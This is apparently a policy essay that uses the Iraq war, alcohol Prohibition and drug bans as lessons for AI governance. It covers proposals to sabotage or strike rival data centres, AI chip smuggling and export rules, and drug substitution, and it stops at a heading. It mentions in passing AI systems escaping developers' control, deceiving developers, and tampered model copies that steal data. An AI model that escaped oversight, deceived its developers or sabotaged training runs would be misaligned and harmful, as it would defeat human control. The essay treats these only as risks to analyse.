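Bush had campaigned against nation-building in 2000, and Iraq was not his administration's main concern in its first months. But several of its senior officials had signed open letters in the late 1990s calling for Saddam's removal. They already had a plan ready when the September 11 attacks came, although Iraq had no part in them. September 11 also strengthened the people in American politics whose general outlook the attacks seemed to confirm.

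Some people who work on AI safety expect the same pattern after a first AI disaster. If terrorists used an AI model to help make a pathogen that killed several thousand people, the most direct remedies would be stronger safeguards on biological questions and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But groups that had already drafted a ban on large training runs, a government takeover of the AI companies or an attack on a rival's data centres could present the disaster as proof that they had been right.

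This lesson comes from one case. Officials who have a plan may do better after a disaster than those who have to improvise, but a plan is dangerous when nobody outside a small group has examined it, or when nobody asks the planners how their measure would have prevented the disaster. Both problems are easier to fix before a disaster than after one.

### Sabotage and force against data centres

The most prominent proposal for acting against a rival's AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. A country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others or lose control of the AI, so they expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,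 after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already exists.

Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying and rises through hidden tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and missile strikes to attacks on things unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary and hope the threat alone will deter reckless projects.

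The preventive-war calculation exposes a problem with this. The attacker loses little by hidden sabotage, so c is small, and the feared loss could hardly be larger. If sabotage sets the attacker back by 1, works half the time and averts a loss of 10,000, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the threat is real exceeds 0.02 percent. A government that reasoned this way would sabotage many harmless projects. Unless the victim retaliated, each mistake would do far less damage than the invasion of Iraq, perhaps ruining a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

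Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training runs often go wrong on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide. These failures could also lead to false accusations. If a software bug ruined an important Chinese training run, Chinese officials who knew of the American strategy might blame the United States, and the accusation would be hard to disprove.

Several of the proposal's other measures would reduce these risks. It calls on governments to state clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. One suggested method is for an AI system to inspect a site and report only whether it complied. Inspections fit Debs and Monteiro's finding that war becomes unnecessary when each side can see what the other is building. The proposal is therefore much safer with inspections, but they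 require a rival's consent, whereas a state could begin sabotage immediately without it.

Others would back a treaty with force. Writing in Time in March 2023, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, in which case a limited war would be the lesser evil. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a voluntary halt, but agree that countries will break an AI treaty unless they fear the use of force.

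Yudkowsky proposed acting if intelligence found that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips. Such a cluster is hard to hide, but intelligence agencies would struggle to learn what it was being used for. The aluminium tubes could have been used in a centrifuge, and a data centre could be used to train a dangerous model, but neither fact shows what the owner intends.

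A treaty could make a repeat of the Iraq war less likely by requiring an inspection before any attack and by letting a technical body, rather than the accuser, decide whether a country had broken the rules. It could also start with steps that governments can undo, such as cutting off chip supplies. None of this would work well against the United States or China, which could defy the inspectors and retaliate. Force is a more realistic threat against weaker countries, but an accuser would also face the fewest consequences for making a false claim against them.

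### Evidence the public cannot see

In 2002 the public could not examine the evidence about Curveball and had to trust officials who had not examined it closely either. Some evidence about AI dangers would have to stay secret for good reasons too. Suppose an AI company's model found a weakness in widely used encryption. The company might report it to the government, restrict access to the details and assure the public that there was no immediate threat, while an intelligence agency pressed for a pause in such research.

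Publishing the details of a danger could help attackers, but without them outsiders could not judge whether the danger was as small as the company said or large enough to justify a pause. An agency that wanted wider powers over AI research could then exaggerate the danger, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation could play it down.

Cryptography offers a check that was missing in Iraq. If a company says it can break a certain code, an independent cryptographer can encrypt a message and ask the company to read it. Success would prove the claim without revealing the method. Other claims about AI threats are harder to test. A finding that a model deceives its developers, or that a foreign laboratory is close to superintelligence, rests on judgment and sources, much as the October estimate did. For such claims, governments could give the raw evidence to outside experts with security clearances,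 including some who doubt the claim, and publish any dissent along with the conclusion. The State Department reached its correct dissent in 2002 without needing better sources than the CIA's.

### Acting before the proof is complete

The Iraq war does not show that governments should wait for proof. If Iraq had not provoked a war by invading Kuwait in 1990, it might well have built a nuclear bomb while American analysts still expected it to need most of a decade. North Korea did get nuclear weapons, and they now make any attack on it far more dangerous. Waiting could do even more harm with AI, because the first conclusive evidence that a system can escape its developers' control may be its escape.

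The inequality used above for war applies to any early measure. When the possible loss is very large, even a small probability of it justifies action, if the action does little harm and is likely to work. A government can reasonably require a company to postpone a release for a month on evidence that would never justify bombing a data centre, because the company loses only a month if the alarm proves false.

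The return of inspectors to Iraq in November 2002 was an early measure of this sort. Iraq let them in under a credible threat of force, and the evidence for making that threat was far from complete. But the inspections caused few deaths and produced information. The United States and Britain made their mistake in March 2003, when they gave up inspections that were still reducing their uncertainty and began an invasion that they could not reverse.

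Supporters of the invasion replied that a large army could not wait in the desert indefinitely, and that Saddam might have gone back to obstruction once it left. These were real problems and might have justified a deadline, but they hardly justified refusing Blix a few more months when evidence was already undermining the main claims about the nuclear programme. The timing could be harder for AI, since a dangerous training run might finish before inspectors reached a conclusion. A treaty could address this by requiring a developer under investigation to pause the run while inspectors work, so that a developer who may be cheating no longer gains from the delay.

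## Black markets under alcohol prohibition and AI chip controls

Most risk-control regimes forbid people to make, sell or own something, and people who still want it look for someone willing to supply it. The standard warning about this is Prohibition, the American ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, which is remembered for gangsters, bribed policemen and poisoned whiskey. People now cite it in arguments over American limits on selling AI chips to China, which smugglers have evaded on a large scale. Research supports the popular belief that Prohibition caused poisonings much better than the belief that it caused murders, and the conditions that led to the poisonings are mostly absent from the chip trade.

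### How a ban creates a black market

A ban makes a product more expensive to supply. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, break an illegal seller's costs into parts. Let c be the cost of supplying one unit legally, A the extra cost per unit of avoiding the police, p the chance of getting caught, and F the punishment per unit, expressed in money. A seller who gets caught also loses the goods. If sellers compete, the price settles at the average cost of each unit that gets through:

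price = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

Suppose a bottle of spirits costs $10 to supply legally. If avoiding the police adds $4, the police catch one shipment in five, and the punishment is equivalent to $10 for each bottle caught, the price is (10 + 4 + 2) / 0.8, or $20.

What happens to sellers' revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. If elasticity stays constant as the price doubles, the results are:

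| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold, compared with before | Sellers' revenue, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 141% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% |
| −1.5 | 35% | 71% |

Becker and colleagues show that tougher enforcement raises sellers' total revenue when the price elasticity of demand is between 0 and −1, and lowers it when demand is more elastic. Estimates for illegal drugs vary widely but cluster around −0.5, so a crackdown usually reduces drug use but increases criminals' revenue.

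Much of that money covers the cost of hiding, lost goods and time in prison, so it isn't profit. But sellers who never get caught make a large profit. In the example, they spend $14 on a bottle and sell it for $20, because the price includes compensation for a punishment they escape.

Illegal sellers also can't use the courts, so a bootlegger whose distributor doesn't pay has to let the debt go or threaten someone. Customers have no inspector to complain to if the drink is bad, and sellers have the money and motive to bribe the police. Under Prohibition, most of the companies that had made alcohol legally left the business, and people who were better at evading or bribing officials took over.

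Becker and colleagues conclude that, with an elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs benefits society only if drug use harms others by more than twice what the drugs are worth to their users. They think a tax could reduce use by more. A $10 tax would also raise the price of the bottle to $20, but the government would have the $10 to spend, whereas under prohibition the black market's costs use it up. The government would still have to punish sellers who evaded the tax. The comparison assumes that legalising a drug does not itself make many more people want it, and Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence on this is unclear.

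### How much Americans drank

Nobody recorded sales of illegal alcohol, so economists infer drinking from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimated that consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed within several years to 60 or 70 percent. It was about the same just after repeal as just before, and returned to its pre-Prohibition level over the following decade. By the end, the law may not have been reducing drinking very much.

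Jeffrey Miron later became more sceptical. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) estimated that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One possible reason is that prices did not rise much, because bootleggers evaded taxes and regulations as well as the ban. Other writers think that alcohol cost at least five times as much under Prohibition as before. If so, and if Americans drank 65 percent as much as before, their spending on alcohol more than tripled. If Miron is right about prices, the gangs took in far less money than is popularly believed.

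Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes, has the best records. It killed an average of 7.3 Americans per 100,000 a year during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But Dills and Miron (2003) point out in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* that the rate began to fall in 1908 and had nearly reached its low by 1919, the year before the national ban. Many writers credited Prohibition with a fall of almost half because they compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925.

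Angela Dills and Miron then analysed death rates state by state, allowing for earlier state bans and other influences, and found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20 percent. The state bans had hardly any effect, which is not very surprising because many were loose. Alabama's, for example, let any citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. The estimate for the national ban is a better guide than the simple comparison of years, but it does not translate directly into a fall in drinking, because cirrhosis usually develops over years and the link between consumption and deaths varied a lot across the 16 countries that Dills and Miron examined.

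### The murder wave

According to published figures, the American murder rate rose until 1933 and then fell sharply. In *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999), Miron compared the national homicide rate over most of the twentieth century with the enforcement of alcohol and drug bans. The rate rose when enforcement did, and he concluded that enforcement was probably the cause.

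The national figures have a serious flaw, however. In 1900 only ten states reported deaths to the Census Bureau, and the rest joined over the next three decades. Owens (2009), in *Are underground markets really more violent?*, shows that the states that joined just before Prohibition had particularly high murder rates. If ten states with 5 murders per 100,000 people are joined by ten equally populous states with 15, the national rate rises from 5 to 10 with no additional murders. Earlier work by Douglas Eckberg traced almost all of the apparent rise to this problem.

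Emily Owens avoided this problem by following individual states from 1900 to 1936 as they banned alcohol or allowed it again. She found that murder rates did not rise on average when states went dry, and she kept that conclusion in the version published in 2011. The growth of cities explained much more of the trend than the bans did.

An average of zero could still hide an increase in gang killings if drunken killings fell. Owens (2014), in *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market*, checked for this by comparing murder rates across age groups. In modern records, victims of black-market violence are 60 percent more likely than other murder victims to be in their twenties, while people killed in fights or by relatives are more often under 20 or over 30. When states banned alcohol, the murder rate for people in their twenties rose by up to 18 percent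 relative to the other age groups, and the gap closed after repeal. The gap was widest in northern, urban states with many immigrants.

The gang violence was probably real, but a fall in drunken killings roughly cancelled it out. The evidence is indirect, because death records from the 1920s rarely include the reason for a killing.

Strict enforcement may also have affected homicide more than the existence of a ban did. South Carolina restricted liquor sales to state-run shops in 1893, and the economist Howard Bodenhorn found that homicide rose by about 30 to 60 percent in counties that enforced the law more vigorously. His finding fits Miron's theory better than Owens's average does, but it comes from a single state.

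### Poison

The clearest harm caused by Prohibition's controls was the poisoning of drinkers. Industry needed alcohol for other purposes, so the government let companies keep making it if they added chemicals that made it undrinkable. Bootleggers bought or stole this "denatured" alcohol and redistilled it to remove the chemicals. In the mid-1920s the government responded by requiring much more methanol, a known poison that is very hard to remove by redistilling, but bootleggers still sold the alcohol for drinking.

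Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, reported 25 deaths from wood alcohol (methanol) in three days of October 1928. He put the national toll from poisoned liquor in 1927 at 11,700. By another estimate, the government's additives killed at least 1,600 people a year. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, consider the existing estimates imprecise and their methods unclear. They made their own by comparing 946 cities between 1933 and 1936, as some allowed alcohol again and others did not. In the cities that allowed it, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent. Extended to all cities with more than 10,000 people, that comes to about 3,277 fewer deaths a year.

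The category includes lightning strikes and other causes as well as poisoning, so the economists had to infer that poisonings caused the change. Most other causes would have moved the number in the opposite direction, since easier access to alcohol should cause more drunken accidents. In data covering a longer period from 360 larger cities, the effect was no longer clear after about four years.

Denatured alcohol existed before Prohibition because the government wanted to exempt industry from the tax on drinks. But few people would have drunk it if they could have bought ordinary whiskey. Officials also chose to make it more dangerous by raising the methanol requirement, even though they knew bootleggers were selling it to drinkers.

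The harm from Jamaica ginger came from a test that measured weight instead of ginger content. "Jake" was a patent medicine, about 70 percent alcohol, that some of the poorest Americans drank because it was cheap. Wilcox (2008), in *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, explains that federal officials required so much ginger in it that it became too bitter to drink. Inspectors checked the ginger content by boiling a sample and weighing what was left. Bootleggers therefore looked for something that would add weight without the bitterness, and one Boston firm used tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate, an industrial chemical that nobody then recognised as a poison.

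In February 1930 a doctor in Oklahoma City saw five patients in one day with a strange paralysis of the legs. Tens of thousands of people across the country developed the condition. They walked with a high, slapping step, and few recovered fully. Two partners in the Boston firm received fines and probation, and one of them later went to prison for two years. A victims' association that claimed 30,000 members asked the federal government for compensation but received none.

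The firm had a reason to add the chemical only because of the ginger rule, which existed only because of Prohibition. Still, the ban did not force anyone to use that chemical, and a careless company could have poisoned people in a legal market too, since the Food and Drug Administration then had no power to demand safety tests before a product went on sale.

### The case for Prohibition

Prohibition has a better record on health than its reputation suggests. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes an American commission that found substantially less problem drinking in the early years, with fewer arrests for public drunkenness and fewer hospital admissions for alcoholism. Recorded consumption in 1934, the first year of repeal, was 37 percent of its 1910 peak. The Depression caused some of that drop, and sales records would have missed whatever people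 still bought from bootleggers. But drinking did not return to its 1910 level until the 1970s.

When national Prohibition ended, states and often individual counties could decide whether to stay dry. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) compares groups of three nearby counties from 1933 to 1939. In each group, one county allowed alcohol, one stayed dry but bordered a county that allowed it, and one stayed dry and had only dry neighbours. Compared with the dry counties that had only dry neighbours, infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent in the counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7 percent in the dry counties that bordered one. Across the country, this would mean 26,960 additional infant deaths in six years.

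The likely cause is drinking during pregnancy, which can reduce a baby's weight at birth. The US Surgeon General first warned about it in 1981, so few women in the 1930s would have known of the danger. But nobody has data on how much mothers drank in these counties. Counties that voted to allow alcohol may also have differed in other ways, although comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem.

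In their later study of cities, Jacks and colleagues compared the two results. Repeal was followed by 3,277 fewer accidental deaths a year in cities and 4,493 more infant deaths a year nationwide. On those two counts alone, ending Prohibition added about 1,200 deaths a year. A full account would also include the chronic diseases caused by drinking, which count in favour of the ban, and the corruption, prison terms and loss of a freedom that many people valued, which count against it.

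In *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), the historian Jack Blocker defends Prohibition as a public health measure that reduced drinking for decades. He argues less convincingly that Prohibition cannot have created organised crime, because organised crime survived repeal. Gangs that grew rich on alcohol could have moved into other businesses in 1933, in which case their survival would be a lasting harm of the ban. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* (Hall, 2010) makes the more modest claim that later partial bans have improved public health with acceptable drawbacks and without needing much enforcement.

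### AI chips on the black market

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling began soon afterwards, though nobody knows its exact scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At roughly $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth about $3.5 billion. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months.

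American prosecutors have brought several large cases:

| Announced | Defendants | Goods | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people who ran a company in California | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Charged |
| November 2025 | Four people in a Florida case | About 400 older Nvidia chips, plus newer ones that officials stopped | Charged |
| December 2025 | A Texas company and its owner | Chips worth at least $160 million, exported or meant for export | Pleaded guilty |
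| March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder | Servers worth about $2.5 billion, many of which allegedly went to China | Charged; the company was not |

These cases show that the trade is large and that some of it may involve industry insiders. They do not reliably show whether smuggling is growing, because the number of prosecutions also depends on how much effort officials put into finding it. In 2025 the bureau that enforces the controls had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

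### Where chips resemble alcohol and where they don't

Demand for AI chips is strong, and a small box of them is worth more than a truckload of whiskey. In mid-2025, Chinese buyers were paying about 50 percent above the usual American price, according to the Financial Times. That markup gives smugglers a good return, but it is much smaller than the fivefold price increase that some writers report for alcohol under Prohibition.

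The two black markets also divide the buyer's money differently. Bootleggers made or imported their own alcohol, so a large part of what drinkers spent went to criminals. Smugglers have to get their chips from the legal supply chain. At a 50 percent premium, about two thirds of what the Chinese buyer pays covers the chip's ordinary price, and the remaining third covers the smugglers' costs and profits.

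Nobody has published a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for chips in China, so it is unclear from the revenue rule whether a crackdown would make smugglers richer. Demand is more elastic when buyers have alternatives, and Chinese companies can buy Huawei's chips or write software that needs less computing power. Better alternatives make it more likely that tougher enforcement would shrink smugglers' revenue, but they also make the controls less useful.

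Almost anyone could make alcohol at home, but only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Officials can therefore concentrate on a few factories and their large customers. There are also fewer buyers than there were drinkers, because a company needs many chips, a great deal of electricity and skilled engineers to train a leading model.

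Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and that one was fixing up to 500 a month. Nvidia is therefore only partly right to say that data centres built from smuggled parts make no sense because it supports only authorised products.

Those repair shops can work openly because Chinese law does not generally forbid buying or selling the chips, which is probably the most important difference from Prohibition. Inside China, a buyer who receives broken chips can sue the seller, so neither side needs a gang to settle the dispute. The part of the trade that breaks American law takes place mostly outside China, between companies, and there is no sign that it has led to killings.

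Corruption is more likely to carry over to chip controls. Bootleggers bribed policemen, but a chip smuggler has more use for a salesman or manager who will not ask where an order is going. The Super Micro charges, if prosecutors prove them, would be an example. Honest companies that check their customers may then lose sales to less careful ones.

Bad chips waste money but do not paralyse anyone. If governments banned some AI models instead, black-market goods could again harm the people who use them. People who wanted a banned model would download copies from strangers, and someone could have altered a copy to steal data or give harmful answers. As with Jamaica ginger, users would find it hard to check what they were getting and would have little hope of compensation.

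### Are the controls worth the smuggling?

The black market in chips has so far caused much less harm than the one in alcohol. Its main effects are criminal profits, some prison sentences and more paperwork for honest companies. The controls have larger harmful effects, such as reducing American sales and encouraging Chinese chipmakers, but those would exist even if nobody smuggled chips.

Smuggling matters more because it reduces the benefit of the controls. Nvidia said that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million of its main AI chips in 2024. The middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is about 11 percent of that, so the controls still left Chinese companies with far fewer of the best chips than their American rivals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been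 money. But xAI's largest cluster that year had about 100,000 chips, so a single Chinese buyer with most of the smuggled chips could have matched the leading American projects.

The controls are meant to keep China from gaining dangerous military or strategic advantages, and limiting its chip supply is only a step toward that. Nobody can observe what China would have done with more chips. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years will value even a short delay, while those who expect slower progress may think the controls mainly help Huawei.

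In December 2025 the Trump administration moved closer to the tax that Becker and colleagues prefer to a ban. It said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Legal sales should take business from smugglers. But the argument for a tax applies when the government wants to reduce overall use. The chip controls are meant to keep chips from particular users, and a tax falls equally on a video company and a military laboratory. Customer approval could distinguish between them, provided that customers tell the truth about how they will use the chips.

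### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them by renting computing power in foreign data centres, often legally, and sending their work there over the internet. The licence rule of November 2026 is an attempt to close this route, and it also covers chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries.

The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effects, but the economics of bans suggests that it could raise the premium smugglers charge. A Chinese company that could rent chips in Malaysia had less reason to buy smuggled ones. If it loses that option and cannot get licensed chips, it may be willing to pay more on the black market. Data centre operators in the five countries who lose Chinese customers will also have a new reason to be careless about who their customers are.

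Rented chips are easier to police than alcohol, however. A large data centre cannot move, and its owner has a lot to lose, including the ability to buy more chips if the United States blocks further sales. The government can also shut off rented computing power after it discovers a violation, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for years. It may therefore be safer to license some rentals for ordinary commercial work, with customer checks and a size limit, than to refuse nearly all of them. Chinese companies that could meet those terms would then have less reason to deal with smugglers.

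## Drug prohibition and the shift to stronger or better hidden products

Besides smuggling, suppliers and users can get around a ban through substitution, which means switching to something less controlled or easier to hide. The longest record of substitution comes from the worldwide ban on drugs, under which the opioid trade has moved from opium to heroin and then to fentanyl, a synthetic drug so strong that a few milligrams can kill. Researchers disagree about how far enforcement drove those moves. The equivalent worry about AI is that limits on chips or large training runs will push developers towards models that are harder for regulators to detect.

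### The UN drug office's own list

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) helps governments carry out the drug treaties, so it had little reason to exaggerate their faults. UNODC's *Making drug control ‘fit for purpose’* (2008) nevertheless lists five unintended consequences of the system:

- A huge criminal black market, in which a drug's price may rise a hundredfold between producer and user.
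- Policy displacement: money and attention go to the police at the expense of public health.
- Geographical displacement, or the "balloon effect": squeezing production in one place makes it swell in another.
- Substance displacement: suppliers and users move to a drug with similar effects and looser controls.
- Stigma, which pushes addicted people to the margins and often keeps them from treatment.

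Substitution includes displacement to other places and to other substances. Critics of prohibition add a third form, a move to more concentrated products.

UNODC also argued that the system had contained drug use. Fewer than 5 percent of adults used an illegal drug in a given year, while about 30 percent used tobacco, which is legal. That comparison assumes that heroin and cocaine would be about as popular as cigarettes if shops sold them, which nobody knows. The figures for opium are better evidence. The world produced about 41,600 tonnes in 1906–07 and 12,600 a century later, although its population had more than quadrupled. China grew most of the earlier crop, and when it suppressed opium in the mid-twentieth century, some production moved to the "Golden Triangle" around Myanmar, Laos and Thailand, but total production still fell.

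### The arithmetic of potency

In 1986 the economist Richard Cowan proposed an "iron law" of drug prohibition: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become". The reasoning is that a smuggler's risk depends mostly on the size of the package. If m is the cost of making one dose, r the cost of smuggling a kilogram (including the risk of arrest) and n the number of doses in a kilogram, then

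cost per dose = m + r/n

Suppose a weak drug costs $1 a dose to make and has 1,000 doses to the kilogram, while a strong one costs $1.50 and has 30,000. Without enforcement, the weak drug is cheaper. If smuggling a kilogram costs $3,000, the weak drug costs $4 a dose and the strong one $1.60. The strong drug is cheaper when smuggling costs more than about $520 a kilogram.

The gap is far wider for fentanyl. According to Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020), a kilogram of fentanyl cost about $5,000 wholesale, compared with $50,000 for heroin, and fentanyl was about 30 times as potent. The amount of fentanyl that could replace a $50,000 kilogram of heroin therefore cost about $167. Fentanyl is also much easier to hide. Meeting a year of American demand would take nearly 3,000 cubic feet of heroin but only about 160 cubic feet of fentanyl, according to RAND's *Synthetic Opioids Are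 an Everything Problem*.

Fentanyl's concentration makes it more dangerous, because a dealer who misjudges a dose by a few milligrams can kill the customer. Deaths involving synthetic opioids in the United States rose from roughly 3,000 in 2013 to more than 30,000 in 2018, according to RAND's *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids*.

Beletsky and Davis (2017) argue in *Today's fentanyl crisis* that enforcement caused the switch from heroin to fentanyl, just as it had moved American drinkers from beer to spirits under Prohibition. But the price gap suggests a simpler explanation. Fentanyl was cheaper per dose even before smuggling costs, since making it requires no poppy fields, and RAND points to better production methods that spread online. Still, part of heroin's high price came from prohibition, so the ban may have helped create the price gap.

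The critics quoted in Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) have good counterexamples. Keith Humphreys, who studies addiction at Stanford, notes that cannabis became stronger in American states that legalised it. Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug policy at Carnegie Mellon, points to the fentanyl pills that Mexican gangs send over the border. Each pill weighs about 120 milligrams but contains only about two milligrams of fentanyl. If bulk mattered as much as the iron law implies, the gangs would smuggle the powder and press the pills in the United States.

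So enforcement gives smugglers a reason to prefer compact drugs, but other costs can easily outweigh that reason, and potency may rise without any ban. Even Beletsky has called the idea a useful rule of thumb and "not an ironclad law".

### A safer pill and more heroin deaths

Substitution between drugs is easier to demonstrate, because one large change in supply happened suddenly. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version approved by the Food and Drug Administration that was hard to crush or dissolve, and stopped shipping the old one that August. OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent over the next four years.

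Heroin deaths more than tripled over the same period, but many other things changed too. To isolate the pill's effect, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. The new pill should have had a larger effect where misuse had been common. Before 2010, heroin deaths were at nearly the same level in both groups and followed the same trend, but they diverged in the year after the change.

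Heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people for each percentage point that the new pill cut OxyContin misuse. In a state of five million people, a half-point drop in misuse would mean about 78 more heroin deaths a year. If the estimate is extended to the whole country, the new pill accounts for up to 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

Some researchers object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues found a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but this rise cannot explain the sharp break in 2010. Their results also held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold prescriptions.

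The reformulation had no detectable effect on total overdose deaths in these years, because a rise in heroin deaths roughly offset a fall in deaths from other opioids. The harm fell partly on people who had not benefited. David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later followed the states for longer and found that illegal markets had grown fastest where OxyContin misuse had been common, and that fentanyl then spread through these markets and raised total deaths.

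### Moving the trade, and fighting over it

The best measurement of geographical displacement comes from Mexico's crackdown on drug gangs after 2006. President Felipe Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) led the campaign, and its mayors generally supported it. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) compares towns where PAN barely won or barely lost mayoral elections between 2007 and 2010. The winner of such a close race is nearly random, whereas comparing all towns would be misleading because violent towns may vote differently.

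Mexican municipalities where the PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants than those where it narrowly lost. More than 85 percent of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the gangs in control and rivals then tried to take their territory.

To find out where the drugs went, Melissa Dell treated Mexico's roads as a network and calculated the cheapest route to the American border that avoided towns with a newly elected PAN mayor. When a predicted route shifted into a town, the value of drugs that police seized there rose by 18 percent. The model had not used any data on seizures, so this is good evidence that traffickers were changing routes. Violence also rose in these towns, though usually by much less than in the towns with the crackdown.

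Cutting supply at its source also affected other countries. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, compared monthly cocaine seizures in Colombia with killings in Mexico, through which most of the cocaine passed. Killings rose when seizures made cocaine scarce, but only in towns where at least two cartels operated. Their explanation is that scarcity raised the total revenue from cocaine, as enforcement does when demand is inelastic, and gave the cartels more to fight over. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they attribute 10 to 14 percent of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009 to the fall in Colombian supply. Most of the rise must have had other causes, including the crackdown that Dell studied.

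### Shortages that saved lives

A cut in supply can reduce deaths even when some users switch to other drugs. In Australia, heroin suddenly became scarce around the start of 2001, and opioid deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001. Some users injected cocaine or methamphetamine instead, but deaths from those drugs did not rise by nearly as much. Police had broken up several large importing groups shortly before the shortage. Poor harvests in Myanmar and the traffickers' own move into methamphetamine may also have contributed, so it is uncertain how much of the shortage was due to enforcement.

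The United States may recently have had a similar shortage. Opioid deaths fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. Kasey Vangelov and colleagues, including Humphreys and Caulkins, argued in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) that fentanyl had become scarce. The likely cause was Chinese restrictions on the chemicals traffickers use to make it, according to *Study* (Driscoll, 2026), a University of Maryland summary. Vangelov and colleagues noted that deaths also fell in Canada, which had very different drug policies. Even Jeffrey Singer, who had defended the iron law before Congress, called the evidence excellent and accepted that a shortage may have contributed to the fall in deaths (Singer, 2026, *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause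 Explanations*).

Others think the shortage explains much less. Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, divided the country into four regions. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the government's national figures showed the purity of fentanyl powder doubling, yet the fentanyl death rate in the Midwest fell by 45 percent. Deaths and purity later fell together, but deaths also moved in step with consumer price inflation, which isn't directly connected to fentanyl. The purity figures are doubtful too, because for part of the period the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had told its laboratories to concentrate on large, purer samples.

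That is a strong objection to using the purity figures as proof, but a weaker one to the claim that there was a shortage, because Vangelov and colleagues also had data on seizures and on Reddit discussions among drug users. A shortage probably saved some lives, alongside treatment, the overdose antidote naloxone and other changes, but nobody can yet say how many.

Traffickers have begun to substitute again, this time with carfentanil, an elephant tranquilliser about 100 times as strong as fentanyl. It had largely disappeared after China banned it in 2017, but DEA laboratories found it 54 times in seized drugs in 2022 and 1,400 times in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Weapons-grade chemical carfentanil surges as dangerous substitute for fentanyl* (2026). DEA intelligence bulletins suggest that Mexican traffickers are adding it to fentanyl that the Chinese restrictions have weakened.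 If so, those restrictions brought back a much stronger drug.

The death counts so far still favour the crackdown. Carfentanil was involved in 413 deaths in 2024, while total opioid deaths fell by about 25,000. Overdose deaths from all drugs fell by another 12 percent in the year to March 2026, though they rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

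### Too little control, and Oregon's experiment

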